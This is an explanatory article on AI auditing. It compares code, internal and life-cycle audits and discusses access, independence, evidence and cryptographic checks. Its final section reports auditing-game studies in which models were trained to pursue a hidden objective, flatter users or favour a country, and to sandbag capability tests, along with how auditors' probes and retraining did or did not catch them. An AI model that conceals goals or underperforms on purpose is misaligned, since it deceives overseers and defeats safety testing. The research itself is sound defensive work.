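# External Code Audits of AI Systems Compared with Internal and Life-Cycle Audits

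## Three kinds of audit and the terms used to compare them

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Companies audit themselves or hire outsiders to do it, and regulators, academics and journalists sometimes audit systems uninvited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists six rules already in force in the European Union, Canada, California and New York City that require an audit or a formal assessment. The word "audit" covers activities as different as reading a program and interviewing the team that wrote it, which support different conclusions.

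Cen and Alur sketch a system that screens job applicants. A program sorts each application into a job category and sends it to the scoring model for that category. The model returns a number between 0 and 1, which the program compares with a threshold to produce a hiring recommendation. Suppose the vendor promises that the system ignores home addresses, and some employers suspect that it favours men.

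In an external code audit, people from outside the company read the program. They can trace the address field through the code to see whether it reaches the scoring model, and they can check whether every job category has the same threshold. If the threshold is set in a file outside the source code, as part of the production configuration, they need that file too. In an internal audit, the company's own staff check the system, ideally staff who did not build it. They may read the same code, but they can also examine the training data, rerun old tests, ask an engineer why the threshold changed last March, and urge management to delay the release. A life-cycle audit covers several stages of the system, from its purpose and data to its deployment, monitoring and retirement. Its auditors would ask whose past hiring decisions the model learned from, what testing took place before launch, and whether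 recruiters ever look at applicants with low scores. Auditors can't learn from the code whether recruiters do this, and if they never do, the system's recommendation is in practice a decision.

The three types of audit can be combined because their names describe different things. "Code" refers to what the auditors examine, "internal" or "external" to who they are, and "life-cycle" to when they look and how widely. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) sorts audits in much the same way, by who, what, how and when. An outside firm might follow the hiring tool from design to deployment and also read its source code, which makes an external life-cycle audit that includes code. A company's security team that reads the scoring program before release is doing an internal code audit. SMACTR, a published procedure for internal audits, covers the whole of a product's development. When an external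 code audit finds something that an internal audit missed, the reason may be that the auditors read the code or that they came from outside, and it takes some care to tell which.

"External" is the least consistently used of these terms. Many authors number the parties instead, but they number them differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a first-party audit as one that a company conducts on its own products, a second-party audit as one conducted by the other party to a contract, such as a city buying a hiring tool, and a third-party audit as one conducted by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do it. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) puts paid contractors in the second-party group and keeps "third-party" for people with no contract, such as journalists, academics and regulators. Cen and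 Alur call the hired outsider "external" and the unhired one "third-party". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) counts even a hired outsider's work as internal if it lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. A consultancy's paid audit of a vendor's hiring tool could therefore be called third-party, second-party, external or internal. From here on, an external audit is any audit by people who do not work for the organisation that builds or uses the system, regardless of whether that organisation pays them or how independent they are.

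### Where the term "code audit" comes from

Programmers have long audited code for bugs, but in research on algorithms and discrimination, the term "code audit" goes back to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which set out five ways of investigating internet platforms. Its model case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which ranked the airline's own flights above better ones. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria used to order flights and the weight given to each. In a code audit of this kind, researchers obtain a copy of the algorithm and examine it.

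In the other four designs, researchers do not examine the program's code. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw or collect that information with their consent. In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated queries and store the answers. In a sock puppet audit, they use software that poses as users, and in a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people for that role. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design the most promising and the code audit unlikely to work.

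External code audits face several obstacles. Platforms guard their algorithms as trade secrets and are unlikely to disclose them unless forced to. Disclosure would also help spammers, which is why Reddit withheld the part of its code that disguises vote counts when it published most of the rest. The code is also hard to interpret, because teams of engineers write these systems and no single line would explicitly show discrimination by race. Behaviour depends on data as well as code, so a harmful pattern may appear only when a particular program processes a particular dataset. Expert programmers who could all read Reddit's ranking code disagreed publicly about what it did, and one way people investigated it was to feed it data and observe the results.

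The worries about secrecy and spammers concern publication, so they lose most of their force when an auditor reads the code in confidence. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledged this when they discussed a proposal to place algorithms in escrow with trusted experts. But even a trusted auditor may struggle to read the code, and its behavior still depends on data. Machine learning has made both problems worse, since much of what a modern hiring model does is not specified in code that a person wrote. Code audits have stayed rare in the published literature.

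### What an audit adds to accountability

People usually call for audits in the name of accountability. The standard definition comes from the public administration scholar Bovens (2007), who describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and they need only be possible, even if the forum never imposes them. Openness alone is not enough, because a company that posts its source code online has not put itself before a particular forum that will judge it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies this model to algorithms, where logs and other records support accountability to the extent that they help an organisation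 give an account to a forum.

In the hiring example, the actor is the vendor, or the employer who uses the tool. The forum might be a city regulator, a court that hears a discrimination claim, or a customer who can cancel the contract. The auditor is usually neither actor nor forum. Bovens observes that audit offices and ombudsmen can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, which is parliament's job. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) makes the more general point that the party with a right to information need not be the party with a right to impose sanctions. An audit provides information, but someone other than the auditor has to understand it and act on it.

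Forensic DNA software shows how audits can inform court decisions and how they can fall short. American crime laboratories use this software to interpret mixed DNA samples. Before using it in casework, a laboratory has to test it and establish the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat these tests as audits in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. They report two federal cases in which the court used the audit's findings to exclude the software's results, because the samples fell outside the laboratory's tested range. They also examined five published audit reports against ASB 018, the national standard for such tests. All five could pass as compliant, but none restricted the software's use based on failures seen in testing, although the standard's developers had intended audits to do so. Knowing that an audit met the standard therefore tells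 a judge little about when to distrust the software.

### Access

The usual vocabulary for what an auditor may see comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who adapted it from security and software testing:

- With black-box access the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. For the hiring tool, that means submitting invented résumés and noting the scores.
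- Grey-box access adds limited information from inside, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, or the activity of some of its artificial neurons.
- White-box access opens the model completely. The auditor can inspect its weights (the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour), follow its internal activity, and fine-tune it, which means retraining it slightly to see what comes out.
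- Outside-the-box access covers material about how developers made the system and how people use it: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

This scheme classes source code as outside-the-box access and weights as white-box access, because the code that trains and runs a model does not contain what the model learned. Two employers could run identical hiring software and get opposite rankings of the same two candidates if their models learned from different past decisions. Cen and Alur add that even the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on other choices made in training, so an auditor needs access to the trained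 model to learn how a particular system behaves. They therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. An auditor who has all of a machine-learning system's source code, but neither its weights nor permission to send it queries, cannot find out how it would score a single résumé. If people wrote all of a system's rules by hand, the auditor can find this out by running the code with the right settings and data.

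Cen and Alur instead count source code as part of white-box access, as does Diakopoulos. When a company announces a "white-box audit", the auditors may therefore have had the code, the weights or both, and it is worth checking which.

### Independence

An auditor's independence depends on who employs the auditor, who pays, who chooses the auditor, who sets the scope, and who controls publication. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

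A company's own employees carry out internal audits, and outsiders carry out external ones. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes internal auditors as having privileged access to documents and data but doubtful independence, while external auditors may have to rely on public information. Diakopoulos says the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out, and prefers to call it an "evaluation" if the product team does the work itself.

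There is unusually good evidence on how audits are affected by who chooses and pays the auditor, though it concerns factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part. For a random half, the experimenters assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool, and had a technical agency repeat a sample of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%, and the plants under it then polluted less.

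The experimenters made these changes together, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant and how much from the repeat readings. Auditing software is also very different from auditing smokestacks. A second team can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a hiring tool is fair. Still, the auditors were outsiders under both systems, and many of them misreported when the plant paid them, so being external did not keep them honest.

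Vendors' control over scope and publication has been a problem in audits of hiring software. According to Raji and colleagues, the vendor Pymetrics helped frame the questions in its "cooperative audit". Its competitor HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope, handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may hardly differ from a self-audit if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides on scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

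Greater distance between auditor and firm can also have drawbacks. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors who return to the same firm year after year tend to grow lenient. But returning auditors also come to understand the firm, and a large data system takes a long time to understand. Lam and colleagues argue that outsiders who run all the tests themselves are poorly placed to judge the rigour of their own testing. They prefer to have the company run the tests and the outsider check its evidence, though they concede that direct testing by the outsider may guard better against rubber-stamping.

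### Evidence

An audit can produce proof about a mechanism, a measurement of outcomes, or a record of process.

Source code is the natural place to look for proof about a mechanism. If no path in the hiring program leads from the address field to the scoring model, that is true for every applicant, which no number of trial résumés could prove. The proof is narrow, since it assumes that the code the auditors read is the code that runs, and it does not rule out the model guessing a neighbourhood from the name of a school. Cen and Alur recount an episode at Facebook that shows the use and limits of this evidence. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind the News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which turned out to amplify emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who read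 the formula in 2017 would have seen the extra weight, but would have had to measure the feed itself to learn its effect.

For hiring, the most common measurement of outcomes is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the system selects, divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares this with the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio of group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of group } g}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

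If the tool recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 27 of 150 women (18%), the impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. US hiring guidance treats a value under 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An auditor can calculate the ratio from the results and the applicants' demographic data, without access to code or weights, but cannot tell from the ratio alone why the rates differ. A value of 0.6 may come from a biased model, a badly set threshold, or a difference between the men and women who applied.

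Records of process include design documents, test logs, approvals, complaints and notes of who decided what. They matter because neither the finished model nor its outputs show what the developers intended or whether they took reasonable care. Cen and Alur point out that under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent. But the auditee writes these records and often selects which ones the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Internal auditors are better placed to notice a missing file, but companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

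The table gives each audit in its plain form, before any of the combinations described above.

| | Access | Independence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| External code audit | Source code, plus production configuration where available; weights only by separate permission | Auditor works elsewhere, but the auditee may still choose, pay and set the scope | Mostly proof about the mechanism |
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, including weights, data and staff | Auditee employs the auditor and controls scope and publication | All three sorts, seldom published |
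| Life-cycle audit | Material from several stages; how much depends on who audits | That of whichever insiders or outsiders carry it out | Mostly records of process, with measured outcomes once the system is in use |

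## Theory: what reading source code can and cannot prove

Someone who reads the source code of the hiring tool can in principle find anything a programmer wrote into it, such as a line that rejects everyone without a driving licence. The reader can also check whether the program uses a given field of the application, such as the address. The training code contains the objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to maximise or minimise. A model that learns to predict whom recruiters hired in the past is a different product from one that learns to predict who did the job well, and a buyer may be unable to tell from a brochure which one is on sale. If the program has no step for handling résumés it fails to read and gives those applicants a score of zero, a reader can notice the omission, but a tester would find out only by thinking to submit an unreadable résumé.

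*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) uses the computer science term "invariant" for a fact about a program that holds for every input. One example is that the address never reaches the scoring model.

Reading the code cannot answer questions that depend on the weights, the training data, the production configuration or the recruiters. For instance, missing settings limited what outsiders could learn from the recommendation code that X published. Most programs also rely on other people's software, and Kroll and colleagues point out that the same line of code can behave quite differently with another version of a library.

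### A rare rule and a learned disparity

Suppose a programmer wrote a rule that rejects anyone with the surname Test, to keep dummy applications out of the live system. The tool would then wrongly reject every real applicant with that surname, say 1 in 100,000 applicants.

An auditor without the code sends the tool 10,000 applications drawn at random from the same population. Each has a 0.00001 chance of triggering the rule, so the chance that at least one does is

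$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99999}\approx 300{,}000$$

queries. Even this assumes that the auditor, looking at one rejection among thousands, can tell that it is wrong. If all 10,000 answers look fine, the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence only error rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate. A tester who thought of trying odd surnames would get there much sooner, but would have to think of it.

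Someone who reads the code can see the rule directly and then confirm it with a single query from a well-qualified applicant named Test. They cannot tell from the code how many people the rule affects, because that depends on who applies.

Reviewers can miss faults even in code they can read. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in publicly available code, but an open-source review missed it, and it then went undetected for two years. Leading commercial tools designed to find that class of error also missed it. Faults can also be hidden deliberately. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that misbehaves while looking innocent to other programmers. The surname rule is easy to catch because it is a single plain comparison. A fault that arises from interactions between distant parts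 of a program may be no easier to find by reading than by testing.

In the second example the code contains no rules about applicants. It loads a file of past applications, fits a standard model to predict which ones recruiters accepted, and saves the weights. With a different file, the same few dozen lines could train a model to predict loan defaults. An auditor now runs the trained model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It selects 300 from the first group and 210 from the second, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21 and the impact ratio is

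$$\frac{0.21}{0.30}=0.70$$

which is below the warning level of 0.8. If the model in truth selected both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this wide about four times in a million, so 2,000 queries are ample.

Reading the code would not reveal that figure, because the same code trained on other decisions could have produced a ratio of 1. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) lists discrimination that emerges in training among the standard weaknesses of code audits. A reader of the code would still learn that the objective is to imitate past recruiters and that no step compares the groups before release, which are both good reasons to measure the ratio.

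An auditor who tests a system with random queries will find faults that occur often, whatever caused them. Reading the source code reveals faults that someone wrote into it, even if they almost never affect the output, so an auditor concerned about both kinds of fault needs both methods.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They disagree with the view, which they consider dominant in legal scholarship, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable.

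The argument that reading source code is not sufficient begins with the difficulties above, that experts misread code and that in machine learning the code shows how the model learned but not the rule it learned. A further difficulty is that a person who has read the rule may still not know whether anyone applied it. For example, a lottery's published program might give each entrant a random number and award prizes to the lowest numbers. Even if the code is flawless, the operator could run it fifty times and announce the run in which a cousin won. Every run is consistent with the code, so reading it would not expose the fraud. Some models also update themselves after every decision, so the version an auditor receives is already out of date.

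They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because an operator can use cryptography to prove certain things about a program while keeping it secret. They mainly want operators to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the operator fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and then applied the same rule to everyone. In the lottery, the operator could commit in advance to the program and a secret number, then combine that number with one from a public source that nobody controls. The combined number determines every random choice in the program, so an overseer can rerun the draw and get the same winners.

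Most of the points about sufficiency also apply to confidential audits, since an auditor bound to secrecy can misread code too. The point about necessity is limited to procedural regularity, which the authors acknowledge is a modest standard, because an operator can apply a bad rule consistently. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. In the second example, the vendor could prove that it applied one fixed model to all 2,000 applicants, and the impact ratio would still be 0.70.

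### What computability theory rules out

Kroll and colleagues also rely on Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that the program finishes and stopping if it is not. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts for it. The checker is therefore wrong in this case, so a checker that is right for every program and input cannot exist.

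Rice's theorem extends the limit shown by the halting problem to the properties auditors care about. A checker that could tell whether any given program ever rejects people because of their address could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program finishes, someone could build a new program that runs it, ignores its output, and then rejects everyone from a certain postcode. The new program discriminates by address if and only if the original finishes, so checking for discrimination would also show whether the original finishes. The same argument applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

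Code audits can still succeed despite the theorem, because it concerns a single method that has to work on every possible program, while an auditor examines only one. It may be easy to settle whether the hiring tool uses the address. Many such programs also cannot run for ever, since a typical scoring model carries out a fixed list of multiplications and additions and then stops. Kroll and colleagues grant that analysts can establish invariants for restricted classes of programs, but they also write that observers can never be certain a system has a property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This claim goes further than the theorem. The surname rule is a counterexample, because anyone can check it completely even though nobody designed it with auditors in mind.

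The practical obstacle to testing every possible input is the number of inputs. If an application consisted of 20 yes-or-no fields, there would be about a million possible applications, and an auditor could try them all. With 60 fields there would be more than 10<sup>18</sup>, and testing them all would take over 36,000 years at a million per second. Reading the code can reduce the number of tests needed. For example, if the program treats all applicants with between five and ten years' experience the same way, one test covers the whole range.

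Designing software to be verifiable helps more than reading its code afterwards. Some programming languages rule out the kind of memory error that caused Heartbleed. Engineers have proved mathematically that an entire operating-system kernel matches its specification, and Airbus uses similar methods on flight software. Such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be unlawful or unwise. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues against the idea that software is inherently beyond understanding. If a vendor tells an auditor that nobody can know what its program will do, the problem lies in how the vendor built it, and computability theory is a poor excuse.

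### The case for testing instead

Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access after comparing four things the auditor might receive: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained "skeleton" of the system (its architecture and how its components connect), and the trained model. Of these, only the trained model is the system that will score applicants. They also see practical advantages in black-box access: the vendor reveals little of its technology, the auditor can try invented applicants before launch, and the same test still works after the vendor replaces the model. Testing human recruiters this way would require them to assess many applications, and they could change their behavior for the test.

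They do not think that black-box access is always enough, and to work out how much more an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical test. Let $g(f)$ be the amount by which a system $f$ exceeds some limit, so that the system complies if $g(f)\le 0$. The auditor begins with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the presumption is compliance, the two hypotheses are

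$$H_0: g(f)\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: g(f)>0.$$

If an auditor presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, and the vendor gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes a violation, the vendor has to prove compliance. The choice makes a large difference for rare faults. Suppose the limit is one wrongful rejection per 100,000 applicants. Under a presumption of compliance, a system with 10,000 clean answers passes, although those answers are hardly evidence that it meets the limit. Under a presumption of violation, the vendor needs about 300,000 clean answers to show compliance at the usual 95% confidence level.

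In 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, Google wrote that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They argue that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Queries also test the system as a whole, so an output filter may hide a badly flawed model. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

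Much of their evidence concerns access to weights, however, while Google's sentence was about source code. For instance, to learn whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, they suggest checking whether its internal activity registers which side a user is on. That check requires access to the model itself, not just its source code. They make more modest claims for code. Retraining a model for a test requires settings that developers may have spent weeks or months refining, and auditors who have the developers' code don't have to find those settings from scratch. Knowing the developers' methods also helps auditors decide where to look for problems, for example when an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data.

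Google's claim is right about the second example but wrong about the first, so "always" is too strong. Google may have a point if "performance" means average accuracy, because a rule that affects 1 applicant in 100,000 barely changes that average. But the applicants it does affect, such as one named Test, would probably want a different measure.

The industry has since put more weight on proportionality. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the trade association DigitalEurope asks for source code access provisions to be removed. CCIA Europe, another trade association, objected to a draft regulation on how the European Commission would evaluate general-purpose models. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) describes the proposed access, which covers source code and weights, as unlimited and disproportionate. This objection concerns cost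 and risk to companies, and it could be correct even if source code is very informative.

### Checking that the audited code is the code that runs

What an auditor proves by reading source code applies to the deployed system only if the vendor runs the same code. The easiest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The auditor records the hash of the code they read and later compares it with the hash of the deployed code. The weights and the production configuration need hashes too, because the vendor could otherwise change the threshold without changing the code.

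A related tool is the cryptographic commitment, a short string that the vendor publishes to bind itself to a particular program without revealing it. The vendor can later open the commitment, revealing the program to a court. Kroll and colleagues note that a vendor could still publish a commitment that it cannot open, or refuse to open one. The court would then know that the vendor had misbehaved, but not what the commitment should have contained.

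When a compiler translates source code into the file that runs, the hashes of the two files have no visible relation. Reproducible builds solve this. The vendor keeps the compiler, the libraries and incidental details such as timestamps constant, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, bit for bit. The auditor compiles the code independently and compares hashes. This mostly takes engineering work, but the auditor also needs the complete set of build tools and has to trust the compiler. Training is much harder to repeat exactly than compiling because it involves random choices and calculations split across many processors. Auditors will usually have to hash the finished weights, which identifies them but does not show that they came from the training code.

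Even then, someone has to check what the live server is running. If the vendor's own software reports the hash, it can report the approved hash while the server runs different code.

With protected hardware, the processor produces that report instead of the vendor. An isolated area of the processor loads the program, computes its hash and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer, and that regulators can use this method only where the required equipment can be installed. The signature also covers only what the chip hashed. If the program reads its threshold from a file that was not hashed, the vendor can still change the threshold.

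A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing why, needs no trusted chip. Kroll and colleagues describe how it would work for a single decision. The vendor makes separate commitments to the program, the applicant's data and the outcome. It then proves that the program produces that outcome when applied to that data, and anyone can check the proof without seeing any of the three. The vendor can also prove further facts, such as that the score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Researchers have since built proofs of this sort for the fair training of decision trees and for fairness during deployment. According to Godinot and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the vendor has to take an active part and that the proofs can require very heavy computation. A valid proof also does not show that the vendor entered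 the applicant's data correctly or that no manager overruled the result.

### Hiding the audit from the auditee

An auditee that can recognise an audit may change its answers. In the second example, the vendor could raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by turning 30 of the second group's rejections into selections. It could do this by altering only those 30 of its 2,000 answers, without changing the live system. Godinot and colleagues propose a defence in which the vendor knows that an audit is taking place but not which of its answers count.

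The vendor and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The vendor runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval, which prevents the vendor from learning which answers it supplied. In outline, an auditor who wants answer number 4,071 makes a list of zeros with a single 1 in position 4,071 and encrypts every entry. The encryption lets the vendor do arithmetic on the entries without seeing their values. The vendor multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the results. Every product except one is zero, so the total is answer 4,071 in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

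To catch a vendor that falsifies answers across the whole candidate set, the auditor includes some "canaries", cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public service earlier. If the vendor falsifies $m$ of $N$ answers, and a canary goes unrecognised with probability $q$, then $k$ canaries expose the vendor with probability

$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

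The authors simulated a provider that wants to hide half of its disparity between two groups. On COMPAS, a well-known criminal-risk dataset, with race as the protected attribute, the provider had to falsify 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68% to 90%. Excluding preparation, retrieval took about 0.12 seconds per query for a one-gibibyte database and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gibibyte one.

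The fourfold increase in falsified answers overstates the gain, because the candidate set was twice as large as the audit sample. If the proportion of falsified answers stays the same, a longer list does not make any one canary more likely to hit one. Detection improved because the simulated provider could not see which answers counted, so to be safe it removed the whole disparity instead of half of it. Where one group was small, the protocol helped little in absolute terms. On a set of social media posts in which the smallest group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 canaries caught the provider 2.8% of the time, up from 1.5%. The provider also still knows the candidate set, and could answer all of it with a fairer model than the one it sells. Only the canaries guard against that, so it would help for the auditor to check the deployed files too.

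A regulator might also use a legal order to hide its activity. The draft EU regulation would let the Commission require companies to switch off any logging that could track its access to their models. The software industry group BSA objects that companies could not then check how the Commission had used its access.

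## Experiments: what auditors find with different levels of access

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults the system has, so nobody can say what share the auditors missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a fault in a system and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can identify it. AI researchers call this an auditing game. Experimenters can also give some auditors more access than others, or give the same auditors more access halfway through, to get some idea of how much the extra access helps.

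### A hidden objective

The best-known game comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from these programs, whether or not the result suited the user.

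*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them found the objective. Those three teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke it into revealing the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed could only query the model, so it had neither the data nor the weights, and one failure can't show which of the two it needed more.

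The training data was also unusually helpful, because it included documents that described the false beliefs in words. A team that searched for the right phrase could more or less read the answer. A hiring tool's training data would contain thousands of past decisions but probably no document stating that recruiters preferred men, so an auditor would have to infer the preference from the statistics.

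Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the agents might win less often on an unfamiliar one.

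An auditor who cannot get the training data may be able to recover part of what was in it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a technique that looks for words that fine-tuning has made more probable. On an open copy of the game, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Given Spanish text, for instance, it found colour words, and one of the beliefs was that graders like colour words in Spanish answers. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched words to it, whereas a blind auditor would have had to work out why colours mattered.

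Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether results like these hold for other flaws. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them needed access to the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, for example by writing the start of the target's reply and letting the target continue.

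Tools for examining or altering a model's internal activity improved results on some models and worsened them on others. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The target began reporting faults it did not have, and the agent investigated them.

The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often neglected its tools. It never used a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. It could also submit ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so the comparisons between tools are more informative than the success rates. Those comparisons also varied with the target, and average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the experimenters had trained the model. This agent found more by asking better questions than by using the extra methods that white-box access allows.

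### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards based on the results. A model is sandbagging if it conceals its abilities in such a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, and a second team of auditors had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. The auditors could compare each model with a smaller one they knew to be honest.

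In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts to see whether a model's scores would jump, and used probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would be expected to get two or three right. They rated all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and declared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, the only model fit to deploy. The rules may have encouraged overconfidence, because the auditors could win only if they rated every sandbagger at least 90% likely to be sandbagging.

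Most of these errors came from black-box methods. The harmless models sometimes behaved oddly, for example by stacking double negatives or switching languages in mid-argument, and the auditors took this for a sign of deceit. New prompts often raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the sandbaggers. One harmless model was a copy of the honest reference model, padded to look bigger. The auditors expected better performance from a model of that size, and rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging.

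The probes did better, giving consistently high readings on Cedar and on no other model. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them over the transcripts. White-box access had therefore produced the right evidence about Cedar but did not change the verdict.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They trained four of the five on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for a jump in the model's score. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors now correctly judged it to be sandbagging. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but wrongly cleared Oak, the other sandbagger, leaving them with two correct verdicts out of five. Oak underperformed on only one test, and the auditors ran out of time before they could retrain it on that test, which would have raised its score by about 35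 percentage points. A harmless model gained 10 points from the same treatment, so a jump in score does not prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Retraining on one example of a task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models on that task. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore not need to detect sandbagging, provided that the developer allows retraining and someone can supply a correct answer.

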